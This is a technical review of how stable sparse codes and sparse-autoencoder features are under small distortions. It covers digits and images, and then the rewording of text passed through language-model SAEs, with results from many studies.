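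For example, suppose two neighbouring strokes have an overlap of 0.6, and their strengths in the code change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 as the digit shifts. The code moves by 1.13 and the image by only 0.72, so the code exaggerates the shift by a factor of 1.6.

For the digit that Luther and Seung examined in detail, the highest overlap between any two of the 122 active elements was about 0.6. Yet the largest sensitivity for that digit, over all possible directions of change, was 6.33, and a single pair of elements would need an overlap of 0.975 to produce that. No two elements in the whole dictionary had an overlap above 0.9, and an overlap of 0.9 would give a sensitivity of only 3.2.

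Combinations of many elements account for the rest of the exaggeration. The code's largest sensitivity to a change in the image is $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of $D_+$, the matrix of active elements. Equivalently, $\sigma$ is the length of the shortest image that the active elements can build with strengths whose squares sum to 1, so it is small if some combination nearly cancels. For example, suppose three active elements of length 1 have an inner product of $-0.48$ with each other. No pair alone can produce a sensitivity above 1.4. But the sum of all three has a length of only 0.35, while its code, with a strength of 1 on each, has a length of 1.73, so the sensitivity in that direction is 5.

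Sufficiently low coherence would rule out such cancellation, but with 122 active elements, that guarantee requires $\mu$ to be below 0.0083. The measured overlap was more than 70 times this limit.

The same analysis explains the order of the three kinds of change. Noise spreads evenly over all 784 directions in pixel space, and the code does not change along the 662 directions that the active elements do not span. The most sensitive direction looks like noise, but random noise has very little of its energy there. Swaps and warps lie mostly within the span of the active elements, and warps tend towards the more sensitive directions. The figure of 6.33 is the maximum for one digit, so a typical warp has a smaller effect.

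### Nearest neighbours and linear probes

Exaggerated distortions should do the most harm to a classifier that relies on distances. Suppose a 7 is 4 units from a slanted copy of itself and 6 units from a 1. If the code doubles the first distance and leaves the second unchanged, the 1 becomes the closer match.

Luther and Seung tested this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar labelled one. They tried between 1 and 3,000 labelled images per digit and averaged the results over five random selections. The classifier reached 97.5 percent accuracy on raw pixels and did worse on sparse codes at every number of labels. Comparing only the directions of the codes narrowed the gap but did not close it.

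A linear probe can avoid this problem if it has enough labels. When a distortion shifts activation from one stroke feature to a neighbouring one, equal weights on the two keep the probe's output the same, as with the slant-specific features for a 7. But the probe has to learn from labelled examples that the weights should be equal. Consistent with this, it did better on sparse codes than on pixels when it had more than about ten labelled images per digit. With fewer, it did slightly worse in every random selection.

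Luther and Seung's most informative comparison was with an untrained network, which had two layers of 7,840 ReLU units with random weights. A linear probe on its output also beat the probe on pixels, and the sparse codes never did better than this random network. Its nearest-neighbour accuracy was almost the same as that of pixels, because a wide enough random layer roughly preserves which images are closest to each other. The random network also did not hurt the probe when labels were scarce.

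This supports the idea that mapping an input onto many nonlinear units makes classes easier to separate, but it undercuts the idea that sparse features are special in this respect. The random network had learned nothing about digits, and on average half of its units are active for any image, so its code is not sparse. Among the sparse codes, higher values of $\lambda$, which make the codes sparser, gave somewhat worse nearest-neighbour results and somewhat worse probe results with few labels.

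The random network had ten times as many outputs as the sparse code, which weakens the comparison because extra units help a linear probe whatever they compute. A random network with 784 outputs might have done worse than the sparse code. Luther and Seung also chose the strength of the probe's weight penalty using its accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates all the probe results. Neither problem affects the nearest-neighbour result, where the sparse codes did worse than the raw pixels.

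### Exact codes and trained encoders

An SAE computes its code in a single pass, and its response to a warp can be quite different. If only the two overlapping strokes are active, then for the change $\varepsilon(d_1 - d_2)$ Makhzani and Frey's inner-product encoder raises one strength and lowers the other by $\varepsilon(1 - d_1\cdot d_2)$, and the sensitivity is

$$\sqrt{1 - d_1\cdot d_2},$$

the reciprocal of the value for exact sparse coding. With an overlap of 0.6 it is 0.63, so the encoder damps the shift as long as the active set stays the same.

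The reconstruction is worse, however. In this example the decoder reproduces only 40 percent of the shift. If the active elements are linearly independent, only one change in their strengths can exactly reproduce a given change in the image, and it is the large one that Luther and Seung measured. The exaggeration therefore comes from reconstructing accurately with overlapping elements, not from the L1 penalty. Most SAEs on language models have encoder weights separate from their decoder weights, so they can fall anywhere between these two cases.

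Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse this limit for language models. The largest singular value of a single-pass encoder's weight matrix limits how strongly the encoder can respond to a change in its input, and they argue that ordinary training keeps this value moderate. When the exact code is too unstable for the encoder to reproduce, they say, the features concerned go dead.

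It is therefore unclear how much of the MNIST result applies to SAEs of any kind. The dictionary was also not overcomplete. The code for the digit examined in detail used 122 of 784 elements (16 percent), whereas Makhzani and Frey's best run on the same dataset used 25 of 1,000 (2.5 percent). A code with fewer active elements has fewer combinations that can cancel. MNIST is also an unusually simple dataset, with one centred digit on a plain background.

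### Pooling, orthogonality and noise

One reply is that sparse codes always need a further step, such as summing neighbouring features. If a stroke's movement weakens one feature and strengthens its neighbour, their sum changes much less than either feature does. Luther and Seung treat several earlier methods as repairs of this kind. Some pool features, adding them up over nearby positions. Another uses video to learn which features to combine, and another splits each feature into a strength and a position so that a classifier can ignore the position.

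Chen, Yun and colleagues (2022), in *Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform*, show that correcting this problem can work well on MNIST. They cut each digit into overlapping patches of 6 by 6 pixels and assigned every patch to the closest of up to 65,536 typical patches. This code is as sparse as possible because only one feature is active, and a small shift can replace that feature with another. They then learned a linear map that places the codes of nearby patches close together, with a constraint that prevents it from mapping every code to the same point, and averaged the results over neighbouring positions. A nearest-neighbour classifier reached 99.3 percent accuracy, compared with the 97.5 percent that Luther and Seung got from pixels with a slightly different classifier.

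Chen, Yun and colleagues also replaced the linear map with other ways of reducing dimensions that ignore which patches are neighbours, and accuracy fell considerably. This suggests that much of the stability comes from the linear map, which uses this extra information. The sparse code supplies landmarks that the map arranges.

Reducing the overlap between active elements could also limit the exaggeration. If they were all at right angles, no direction would have a sensitivity above 1. Luther and Seung mention adding a penalty that pushes the elements apart, but suspect that it would work less well for large dictionaries, where some overlap is unavoidable.

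Chaudhry and colleagues leave the overlap in place and add a penalty $\lambda_2\|z\|^2$ to the L1 objective. They prove that the sensitivity of the exact code then cannot exceed $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$ for any dictionary. This bound is loose at $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$, the setting they used on language models, where it is about 35, more than five times the highest value in the MNIST example. Lowering the bound to 2 would take a penalty about 300 times stronger, and they warn that too strong a penalty makes the code dense.

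Earlier work found that a linear classifier on sparse codes resists adversarial perturbations, which are small changes designed to cause errors, better than an ordinary trained network does. Luther and Seung accept this finding and see no conflict with their own. Adversarial perturbations of an ordinary network look like noise, which sparse codes mostly ignore. The earlier work also found robustness in the classifier's output, which can stay stable while the code beneath it changes a great deal, as the probe with two equal weights shows.

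### SAEs on model activations

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published the equivalent experiment for SAEs on the activations of a language model. The closest work, by Chaudhry and colleagues, examines the dictionaries. They show that without their extra penalty, the stability of the exact L1 code depends on the same smallest singular value as in the MNIST analysis. They also found near-duplicate elements in the TopK SAEs they trained, with a highest overlap of 0.99 on Pythia 70M and 1.000 to three decimal places on Llama 3.1 8B. A pair with an overlap of 0.99 could produce a sensitivity of 10, but only if both features are active for the same token, which may be rare for near-duplicates.

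Learned SAE dictionaries approximately satisfy the length condition of Nelson and colleagues, which rules out combinations of features that nearly cancel. The condition fails badly on MNIST, where the singular values of the active elements differed by a factor of 20. Modern SAEs may therefore exaggerate small distortions less than the MNIST codes did, possibly because they activate a much smaller share of their features.

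Experiments that change the text have so far counted the features that switch on or off, which does not show whether the sparse code changed more than the activation vector did. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared a noun such as "shovel" with the same noun after one or more compatible adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". Adding the adjectives typically switched off between 20 and 60 percent of the features that had been active on the noun. They concluded that overlap between dictionary elements probably does not explain the losses by itself. The adjective also changes the activation vector that the language model computes for the noun, so part of the change may be real. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that rare features close to the TopK cutoff often drop out when someone rewords a text.

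A similar test on an SAE would be easy to run. It would compare the ratio $\|\Delta z\|/\|\Delta x\|$, where $x$ is the model's activation vector, between pairs of sentences with the same meaning and pairs with different meanings. If the ratio were higher for rewordings than for changes of meaning, the SAE would show the same pattern as sparse coding on digits.

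## Measured invariance of image features, and the part played by pooling

Luther and Seung's result concerns whole codes, but individual features can be more stable than the code they belong to. In 2009 Goodfellow and colleagues measured the invariance of individual hidden units in several hundred networks trained on unlabelled photographs. They found that sparsity made the units somewhat more invariant. *Pooling*, which merges the responses of several related units into one number, produced larger gains in their tests and in other work of the period.

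### The invariance score

The score compares how often a unit fires on altered versions of its best inputs with how often it fires on inputs in general. A unit fires on an input when its activation exceeds a threshold, and Goodfellow and colleagues set each unit's threshold so that it fired on 1 percent of random inputs. This 1 percent is the global firing rate $G(i)$ of unit $i$. They then found the set $Z$ of inputs that activated the unit most strongly and made a set $T(z)$ of slightly altered versions of each one, for example by rotating it a few degrees. The local firing rate is the share of altered inputs on which the unit still fires:

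$$L(i) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z}\frac{1}{|T(z)|}\sum_{x \in T(z)} f_i(x), \qquad S(i) = \frac{L(i)}{G(i)}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is 1 if the unit fires on $x$ and 0 if it does not, and $S(i)$ is the invariance score.

Suppose a unit detects vertical edges, fires on 1 percent of all inputs, and fires on 30 percent of the shifted versions of the edges that activate it most. Its score is 0.30 / 0.01 = 30. The highest possible score is 100, for a unit that fires on every altered version. A unit that fires at random scores 1. A feature with the constant value 3 also scores 1, because no threshold makes it fire on only 1 percent of inputs. It fires on all of them, so both rates are 100 percent.

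The 1 percent rule suits the dense units of 2009 better than the features of a modern SAE. If a feature is exactly zero on 99.9 percent of inputs, it can fire on more than 0.1 percent of them only if the threshold is below zero. It then fires on every input and scores 1 however invariant it is. The score would need a lower target rate for such features.

Goodfellow and colleagues scored a whole network by averaging the scores of its best units or, in some experiments, of all its units. Averaging only the best avoids penalising a network that uses some units for an object's identity and others for its position, since the position units' outputs should change when the object moves.

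### Gratings and video

They altered the inputs in two ways. The simpler test used gratings, which are images of evenly spaced parallel stripes. They found the grating that activated a unit most strongly, then slid the stripes sideways to test translation or turned them to test rotation.

Gratings can show only a few kinds of change, so the other test used video of natural scenes, filmed at 60 frames per second. The altered versions of an image patch were the patches at the same place up to five frames (a twelfth of a second) earlier or later. Separate videos showed translation, rotation in the plane of the image, and 3-D rotation, which changes the viewing angle. The networks had trained on still photographs from other places. The two tests agreed well on translation but less well on rotation, perhaps because the researchers turned the camera by hand, which added other movements.

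### Sparsity, weight decay and depth

Goodfellow and colleagues trained 378 autoencoders with one hidden layer on 14-by-14-pixel patches. They varied the target for each unit's average activation, as in Ng's sparsity penalty, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The average score on the video test was 25.88 without either penalty and 32.41 with the best combination, so the average unit fired on about 32 percent of the altered inputs instead of 26 percent.

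High scores lay along a curved ridge, where more of one penalty could make up for less of the other. The highest-scoring networks had learned edge detectors. Some badly tuned networks, in which every unit learned almost the same function, scored very low. Goodfellow and colleagues interpret the ridge as the region where an autoencoder has to discard some information but can still find patterns in its input.

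This is direct evidence that sparsity can increase invariance, but the gain is modest, and weight decay accounts for an unknown part of it. The gain may also be slightly exaggerated, because the scoring was based on the assumption that a unit signals its feature with a high activation. That is reasonable for sparse units, but a unit trained without a sparsity penalty may signal with a low activation instead and so receive too low a score.

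Adding layers increased invariance less than choosing the right penalties did. The comparison used weight decay but no sparsity. It covered 73 networks with one to three layers, and the best network of each depth was retrained 100 times from new random weights. The gain from depth was statistically clear but small. Deeper networks were slightly less invariant to translation and more invariant to both kinds of rotation. The paper calls the improvement modest, but the abstract on the conference's website makes the stronger claim that deep autoencoders become invariant to increasingly complex transformations with depth.

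### A network with pooling built in

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a convolutional deep belief network, another kind of layered network that learns without labels. It applies each filter at every position in the image. A max-pooling step follows each layer of filters and keeps roughly the largest response in each two-by-two block of neighbouring positions. If an edge moves by one pixel within the block, the maximum stays about the same.

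| Test | Score after layer 1 | Score after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gratings, translation | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Gratings, rotation | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, translation | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, 3-D rotation | 10.7 | 19.3 |

The second layer raised the score for translation in video by about half and the score for 3-D rotation by about 80 percent, even though pooling over positions does not directly provide invariance to viewing angle. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that stacking autoencoders alone may not be enough to get invariance, and that max-pooling and weight sharing were successful ways to get it.

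The scores in the table can't be compared with those of the autoencoders, because the units see patches of different sizes. Comparing the network's two layers doesn't isolate the effect of pooling either, because each unit in the second layer sees 31 by 31 pixels and each unit in the first sees 11 by 11. The network also had a sparsity penalty, and there was no version without pooling.

None of the networks learned to detect objects. Goodfellow and colleagues measured how informative each unit's activity was about the categories in Caltech 101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object, and no network did well. The units could keep responding to an edge as it moved, but this is much simpler than responding to chairs across different pictures.

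### Separating "what" from "where"

Sparse feature learning had already used pooling for two years. *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition* (Ranzato, Huang and colleagues, 2007) proposed a way around the conflict between invariance and reconstruction. Its encoder produces an invariant code for *what* is in the image and a separate list of *where* each feature occurred. The decoder uses both, so the "what" code does not need to contain positions.

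They illustrated this with images of 17 by 17 pixels, each containing two crossing bars in any of four orientations and 25 positions. The network had four filters of 7 by 7 pixels. It applied each filter at all 121 places where it fit, kept the largest response as "what", and recorded its place as "where". The decoder drew each filter's pattern at the recorded place, with the recorded strength. After a few thousand images, the filters detected the four orientations. Two images with bars at the same orientations had the same four-number code wherever the bars were.

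An ordinary autoencoder with four hidden units learned no bar detectors, and its code changed when the bars moved. The comparison was uneven because its decoder received only four numbers, while the other decoder also received four positions.

With a sparsity constraint added, the same method learned 50 filters from handwritten digits. The filters looked like parts of digits, and no two were shifted copies of each other. The group's 2006 system, which had no pooling, did learn shifted copies. Overlapping copies like these made Luther and Seung's codes very sensitive to warps.

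For classification, Ranzato and colleagues stacked two levels of filters, each followed by max-pooling over two-by-two blocks of positions. The resulting features tolerate shifts of only a few pixels and keep a coarse map of where things are. The researchers then trained a small neural network on these features, using between 300 and 60,000 labelled digits. The table gives the percentage of test digits the network misclassified, along with results for two other ways of setting the filters.

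| Labelled digits | Filters learned without labels | Filters learned with labels | Random filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.18 | 10.63 | 8.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.21 | 4.48 | 4.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.09 |
| 60,000 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

Learning filters without labels helped most when labels were scarce. With all 60,000 labels, the error was 0.64 percent, close to the best published result of 0.60 percent. Surprisingly, the same architecture and pooling with untrained filters (right-hand column) classified more than 99 percent of digits correctly.

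On Caltech 101, with 30 labelled images per category, the method reached an average accuracy of 54 percent, compared with about 66 percent for the best hand-designed systems. An almost identical network trained only with labels classified every training image correctly but only 20 percent of test images. A nearest-neighbour classifier on the learned features also got only about 20 percent, so images of the same category did not generally have similar features. The features tolerated small shifts but still reflected most of the differences between two photographs of a chair.

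Ranzato and colleagues used sparsity to find good filters and pooling to provide invariance. The classifier did not receive the sparse code, which was nearly binary and did not carry enough information for classification. After learning the filters, they therefore replaced the function that made the code sparse with a smoother one.

### Why random filters work

In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) tried to explain results like those in the right-hand column. An earlier study had found that a one-layer network with random filters and pooling reached 53 percent accuracy on Caltech 101, and that pretraining and fine-tuning the filters raised this only to 54.2 percent.

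Saxe and colleagues analyzed a unit that applies one filter at every position, squares the responses and adds them up. If the filter wraps around at the edges of the image, shifting the image by one pixel moves every response over by one place and leaves the sum unchanged. This is true of any filter, so the unit is perfectly invariant to such shifts before any training. The unit is also selective. They proved that, among images of equal strength, a pattern of stripes at the filter's strongest frequency activates it most, wherever the stripes are positioned. The result holds approximately for filters in real networks, which don't wrap around.

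To test the importance of weight sharing, researchers gave each position its own random filter. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points on NORB and 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Both sets were in greyscale. These networks still did better than a linear classifier on raw pixels. On the standard version of NORB, a network with random filters reached 95.2 percent, compared with 96.1 percent for a trained network of similar design.

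Learning mattered more on harder images. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the best trained network reached 59.5 percent accuracy and the best random one 53.2 percent, though the trained networks had also been fine-tuned with labels. Random filters also fail in deeper networks. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) reports that accuracy in a larger network was close to chance once the first three layers had random weights, though different layer sizes or initial weights might have given better results.

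### Learning which features to pool

Pooling neighbouring positions makes features invariant to shifts but to little else. In the 2009 paper *Learning Invariant Features through Topographic Filter Maps*, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and colleagues wanted training to determine which features to group together. They started from a problem that Luther and Seung later measured, describing the codes from ordinary sparse coding as "sparse, but not invariant".

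Their method arranges the features on a grid, divides the grid into overlapping neighbourhoods, and applies the sparsity penalty to neighbourhoods instead of single features. The penalty for neighbourhood $P_i$ is

$$v_i = \sqrt{\sum_{j \in P_i} w_j z_j^2}$$

where the weights $w_j$ are largest at the centre. Leaving the weights aside, suppose that two features are each active with strength 1. If they are in different neighbourhoods, the penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$. If they share one, it is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. An L1 penalty would be 2 either way. Training therefore moves features that tend to be active together into the same neighbourhood, and in natural images these are edges with similar positions, angles and widths.

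The pooled values $v_i$ then serve as the features. In the earlier example of two neighbouring strokes, a small shift changed their strengths from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9. The pooled value is 0.91 before and after the shift, but it drops to 0.71 halfway through, when both strengths are 0.5.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues ran the comparison that Goodfellow and colleagues lacked. They trained the same algorithm twice, once with features grouped into neighbourhoods and once with each feature in a neighbourhood of its own, which is ordinary sparsity. They then shifted 100 image patches by up to 16 pixels, with and without a 25-degree rotation, and found that the pooled features changed less. This is the clearest evidence from the period that sparsity alone was not enough and that pooling supplied much of the invariance, although the results appear only as curves for one patch size.

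The classification tests compared the pooled features with SIFT, the standard hand-designed description of image patches at the time, and not with the unpooled version, so they do not show whether the added invariance improved accuracy. The pooled features did better on digits, with an error of 1.0 percent against 1.5 percent for SIFT, and about as well on Caltech 101. Making SIFT invariant to rotation did lower its accuracy on Caltech 101, from 51.2 to 45.2 percent. Objects in photographs are usually the right way up, so the angle of an edge helps to identify them.

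*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) used a similar penalty on a far larger scale. Its sparse autoencoder had a billion connections and trained on 10 million frames from YouTube videos for three days on 1,000 machines. The best unit for detecting faces classified 81.7 percent of test images correctly as face or not face, compared with 64.8 percent for answering "no face" every time. The unit also kept responding when faces changed in size, moved or turned to the side, though this test used only ten images or sequences for each change. Other units responded to cats and human bodies.

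Two years earlier, no unit in the networks of Goodfellow and colleagues had come close to this result. Pooling alone cannot explain it, because the best unit in Le and colleagues' network scored only 67.0 percent with random weights. Weight sharing cannot explain it either, because each position had its own filters. The result depended heavily on the training data, since the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5 percent after Le and colleagues removed the frames in which a face detector found a face.

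### Grouping by time and copying by transformation

Features that represent the same thing often become active one after another as an object moves. Gregor and LeCun (2011), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Invariant Representations*, used this to learn which features to group. They made short clips by sliding a window across photographs, one or two pixels at a time, computed a sparse code for each of three frames, and added up the sizes of each feature's activations across the frames. A second sparse layer then learned which features tended to appear together in these sums. An active unit in the second layer lowers the sparsity penalty on the features in its group.

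Gregor and LeCun's toy example shows the principle without any movement. Each image contains lines in one of four orientations, at some of ten positions. The first layer learned one feature for each of the 40 possible lines. The second layer used only four units, one for each orientation, and each responded in the same way wherever its lines were. After training on photographs, first-layer units responded to edges in a narrow range of positions, and second-layer units responded to edges in a much wider range. Gregor and LeCun did not test classification.

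The groups don't have to be learned if the nuisance variation is known in advance. In *Learning Invariant Representations with Local Transformations*, Sohn and Lee (2012) gave every filter a set of transformed copies, such as the same stroke at 16 angles. At most one copy can be active at a time, and the pooled feature indicates whether any copy is active. They built this into a restricted Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic relative of the autoencoder, and showed how to adapt it to autoencoders and sparse coding. Erdogan and Lucic apply a related idea to SAEs on model activations by learning how rotating an image changes the activations.

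On randomly rotated digits, the copies reduced the error rate from 15.6 to 4.2 percent. On digits of varying size, they reduced it only from 6.1 to 5.5 percent. On colour CIFAR-10 images, where no single transformation explains the variation, combining small shifts, rotations and changes of scale raised accuracy from 72.4 to 78.8 percent. The sparse-coding version gained less, from 79.4 to 80.7 percent.

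Both sides of the main comparison were sparse, so the gain came from the transformed copies. This is the closest that work of the period came to showing that invariance itself improves classification. However, a thousand filters with 16 copies each amount to 16,000 detectors, and a more varied set of detectors may help for reasons other than invariance. The classifier received the same number of inputs in both cases, so the gain did not come simply from giving it more inputs. Sohn and Lee did not measure the invariance of the features directly.

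### What replaced sparse features and pooling

*Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018) compared convolutional networks with and without pooling between the layers, all trained to classify photographs. It measured how far each layer's representation moved when an image was bent slightly, relative to the typical distance between the representations of two different images. Before training, the networks with pooling were more stable. Training made them less stable, and the two kinds ended up about equally stable. The networks without pooling had learned smoother filters, which have an effect similar to that of pooling.

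These networks were trained with labels, and ignoring small distortions helps a network classify images. An autoencoder's training doesn't reward this, because the autoencoder has to reconstruct the distortions too. Ruderman and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with the earlier results, in which networks that learned without labels relied on invariance that their designers had built in.

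Pooling also gives invariance only to the kinds of change it pools over. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), averaging each feature over the whole image made networks much more robust to shifts but did not significantly help with rotation or changes in size.

Sparse autoencoders and the pooling methods built on them have been replaced, as a way of training image features, by networks trained on pairs of altered images. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which makes two random variants of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to give both the same representation. There is usually no decoder, so the network doesn't have to keep the position or colour of anything. *Implicit Data Synthesis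 for Contrastive Unsupervised Data Augmentation* (2026) describes methods of this type as dominant in learning from unlabelled images.

A network could satisfy this objective by giving every image the same representation, which is the constant-feature problem again. According to *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026), current methods differ mainly in how they prevent this. For example, some push the representations of different images apart, and others force the features to be uncorrelated.

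But strong invariance removes information about orientation and scale that some tasks need. Lee and colleagues tried to restore it by also training for equivariance. Classification accuracy fell when they did this close to the network's output. When they did it in a middle layer and left the output invariant, accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose by 0.84 percentage points, and the network also became better at locating objects. This resembles the 2007 arrangement, in which the network kept the "where" information and passed the "what" information to the classifier.

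Training on pairs requires knowing which changes do not matter. *Implicit Data Synthesis* points out that the standard alterations can corrupt the signal in scientific images, and that text has no clear equivalent of cropping or flipping. One method for sentences avoids the problem by passing the same sentence through the network twice, with different units randomly switched off each time, and training the two outputs to match.

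## Whether features of language-model SAEs survive rewording

Researchers test the invariance of language-model SAEs by taking a text on which a feature fires, having another language model write a paraphrase or a similar text, and checking whether the feature still fires. Most interpretable features still fire most of the time, but the results depend heavily on how researchers make the test texts and which features they leave out.

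### Invariance that comes from the language model

Some of a feature's stability under rewording may come from the language model beneath the SAE. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, looked for this kind of invariance in the activations themselves, without an SAE. They took a text, several paraphrases of it and several texts with other meanings, and recorded how far each one moved the activation vector at a given layer. Then they searched for directions $v$ that make this ratio large:

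$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^\top S_{\text{meaning}}\, v}{v^\top S_{\text{paraphrase}}\, v}$$

The ratio divides the average squared movement along $v$ when the meaning changes by the average squared movement when only the wording changes. If paraphrases move the vector by about 0.1 along some direction and changes of meaning move it by about 1, the ratio is 100. Dasgupta and colleagues found directions like this in particular ranges of layers, and changes of meaning moved the activations mostly outside the directions that paraphrasing affects.

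Part of a language model's activations is fairly stable under rewording, and the rest is not. An SAE has to reconstruct both, so some of its features very likely depend on the wording.

Bolik and colleagues tested whether the SAE adds anything to the structure already in the model. They put nouns into the sentence "This is a ___." and grouped them by how many active features they shared, to see whether the groups matched human categories such as birds. The sets of active features did no better than the raw activations, and in many settings the best SAE result was worse than the best result from the model's own word embeddings. Within a category, shared features did not capture the human judgement that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The SAE's similarities were closer to the model's own than to human ones.

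Some research already relies on SAE features being invariant to rewording. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) measures whether a paraphrase keeps a text's meaning by comparing the SAE features of the two. If features also respond to wording, this comparison will show a loss of meaning where there is none.

### How much of the active set survives

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured how much of the active set stays the same when a sentence appears in a different form. The measure is the Jaccard index, the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one:

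$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It looks harsher than a simple percentage. If each text activates 20 features and they share 15, the index is 15/25, or 0.6.

Karne used 300 sentences from a translation benchmark and applied SAEs to every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Each SAE has 16,384 features, of which only about 10 to 20 are active at a time. Claude wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them. Serbian was useful because it has two alphabets, and software can convert one to the other letter by letter without changing a word.

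| What differs between the two texts | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

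An overlap of 0.63 means that rewording an English sentence replaced a little under a quarter of its active features, assuming both versions activate about the same number. The fourth row is the best evidence that some features respond to meaning, because the two texts have almost nothing in common except their meaning, yet they share three times as much of their active sets as unrelated sentences do. This overlap reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Karne did not compare the 0.63 with the overlap between unrelated English sentences, so some of it may come from features that fire on almost any English text.

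Overlap between whole sets can hide the failure of individual features. Researchers usually identify a feature by a short label, which a language model writes after reading the texts that activate the feature most. Karne selected features whose labels describe content and which fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then tested them on the Serbian translation. They failed to fire on the Serbian up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. They also failed on the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one, although the two contain the same words. Karne warns that this selection exaggerates the gap between English and Serbian, but it does not favour either alphabet. Someone using one of these features to screen messages in several languages could not tell from its label that it works less well in Serbian.

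SAE features can also change more when the text around a prompt changes than when its wording does. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, took 1,000 prompts and either added irrelevant context, changed the format around the prompt, or made small edits to its punctuation and words. They then ran the prompts through 27 published SAEs on eight language models. In every SAE, the added context and formatting caused larger recurring changes in the features than the small edits did. Mei and Ma also trained linear probes on SAE features to recognise harmful prompts, and between 4.2 and 9.5 percent of the probes' decisions flipped, depending on the kind of change.

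### New texts of the same kind

For each feature tested in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 short passages on which it fired, including the ten where it fired most strongly. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of new passages on which it fires. For example, a feature that fires on mentions of watermelons might be tested on a sorbet recipe and a story about an eating competition. If it fires on eight of the ten new passages, its sensitivity is 0.8.

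They did not give the model a description of the feature. In early trials, including one made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because automatic descriptions are often too general. Omitting the description also means that a poor description can't be the cause of a low score.

The most detailed results come from an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Of the features tested, 1,347 had a high interpretability score, which means that another language model could use a description of the feature to predict where it fires. Only 82 of these (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, meaning they fired on at most half of their new passages, and 23 (2 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or lower. Sensitivity had almost no correlation with how often a feature fires (−0.06) and only a weak one with interpretability (0.24), so neither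 measure is a good guide to which features will fail.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written bad passages. To check, Tian and colleagues had people rate passages without knowing where they came from. Of 62 new passages that had failed to activate their feature, the raters called 79 percent indistinguishable from the originals and only one unrelated. They called 83 percent of the passages that did activate the feature indistinguishable. Some failures occurred because the word that should have activated the feature came too early in the passage. In about 30 percent of the new passages, five or fewer tokens came before that word, and features failed more often on these. Eight interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and this may be the reason for three of them.

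Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. Sensitivity also fell with width in seven types of SAE at smaller scales, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to avoid the problems of very wide dictionaries.

These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues skipped features that fired too rarely to supply 15 passages from 2 million tokens. They also dropped any feature that failed to fire on more than a tenth of its own passages after trimming these to ten tokens on either side of the activating one. The filtering excluded 51 percent of features in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79 percent in those with a million. In 112 smaller SAEs, it raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Some of the excluded features probably need a long context to fire, and those could be among the most abstract.

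A high score is also weaker evidence that a feature survives rewording than it seems, because the prompt asked GPT-4.1-mini to keep whatever the original passages had in common. One feature in the paper fires on the word "resource" in code and in ordinary prose, and all the new passages for it contain that word. A feature that only detects a word can therefore score 1. The method tests whether a feature fires consistently on its own kind of text, whatever that kind is.

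### Features near the cutoff

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts, checked the paraphrases by hand, and counted how many of the features active on the original were still active on the paraphrase. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, with three widths and three values of $k$, and paid particular attention to rare features, which fire on 0.5 to 5 percent of tokens.

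| Active features $k$ | Sensitivity of rare features | Inputs with almost tied scores at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

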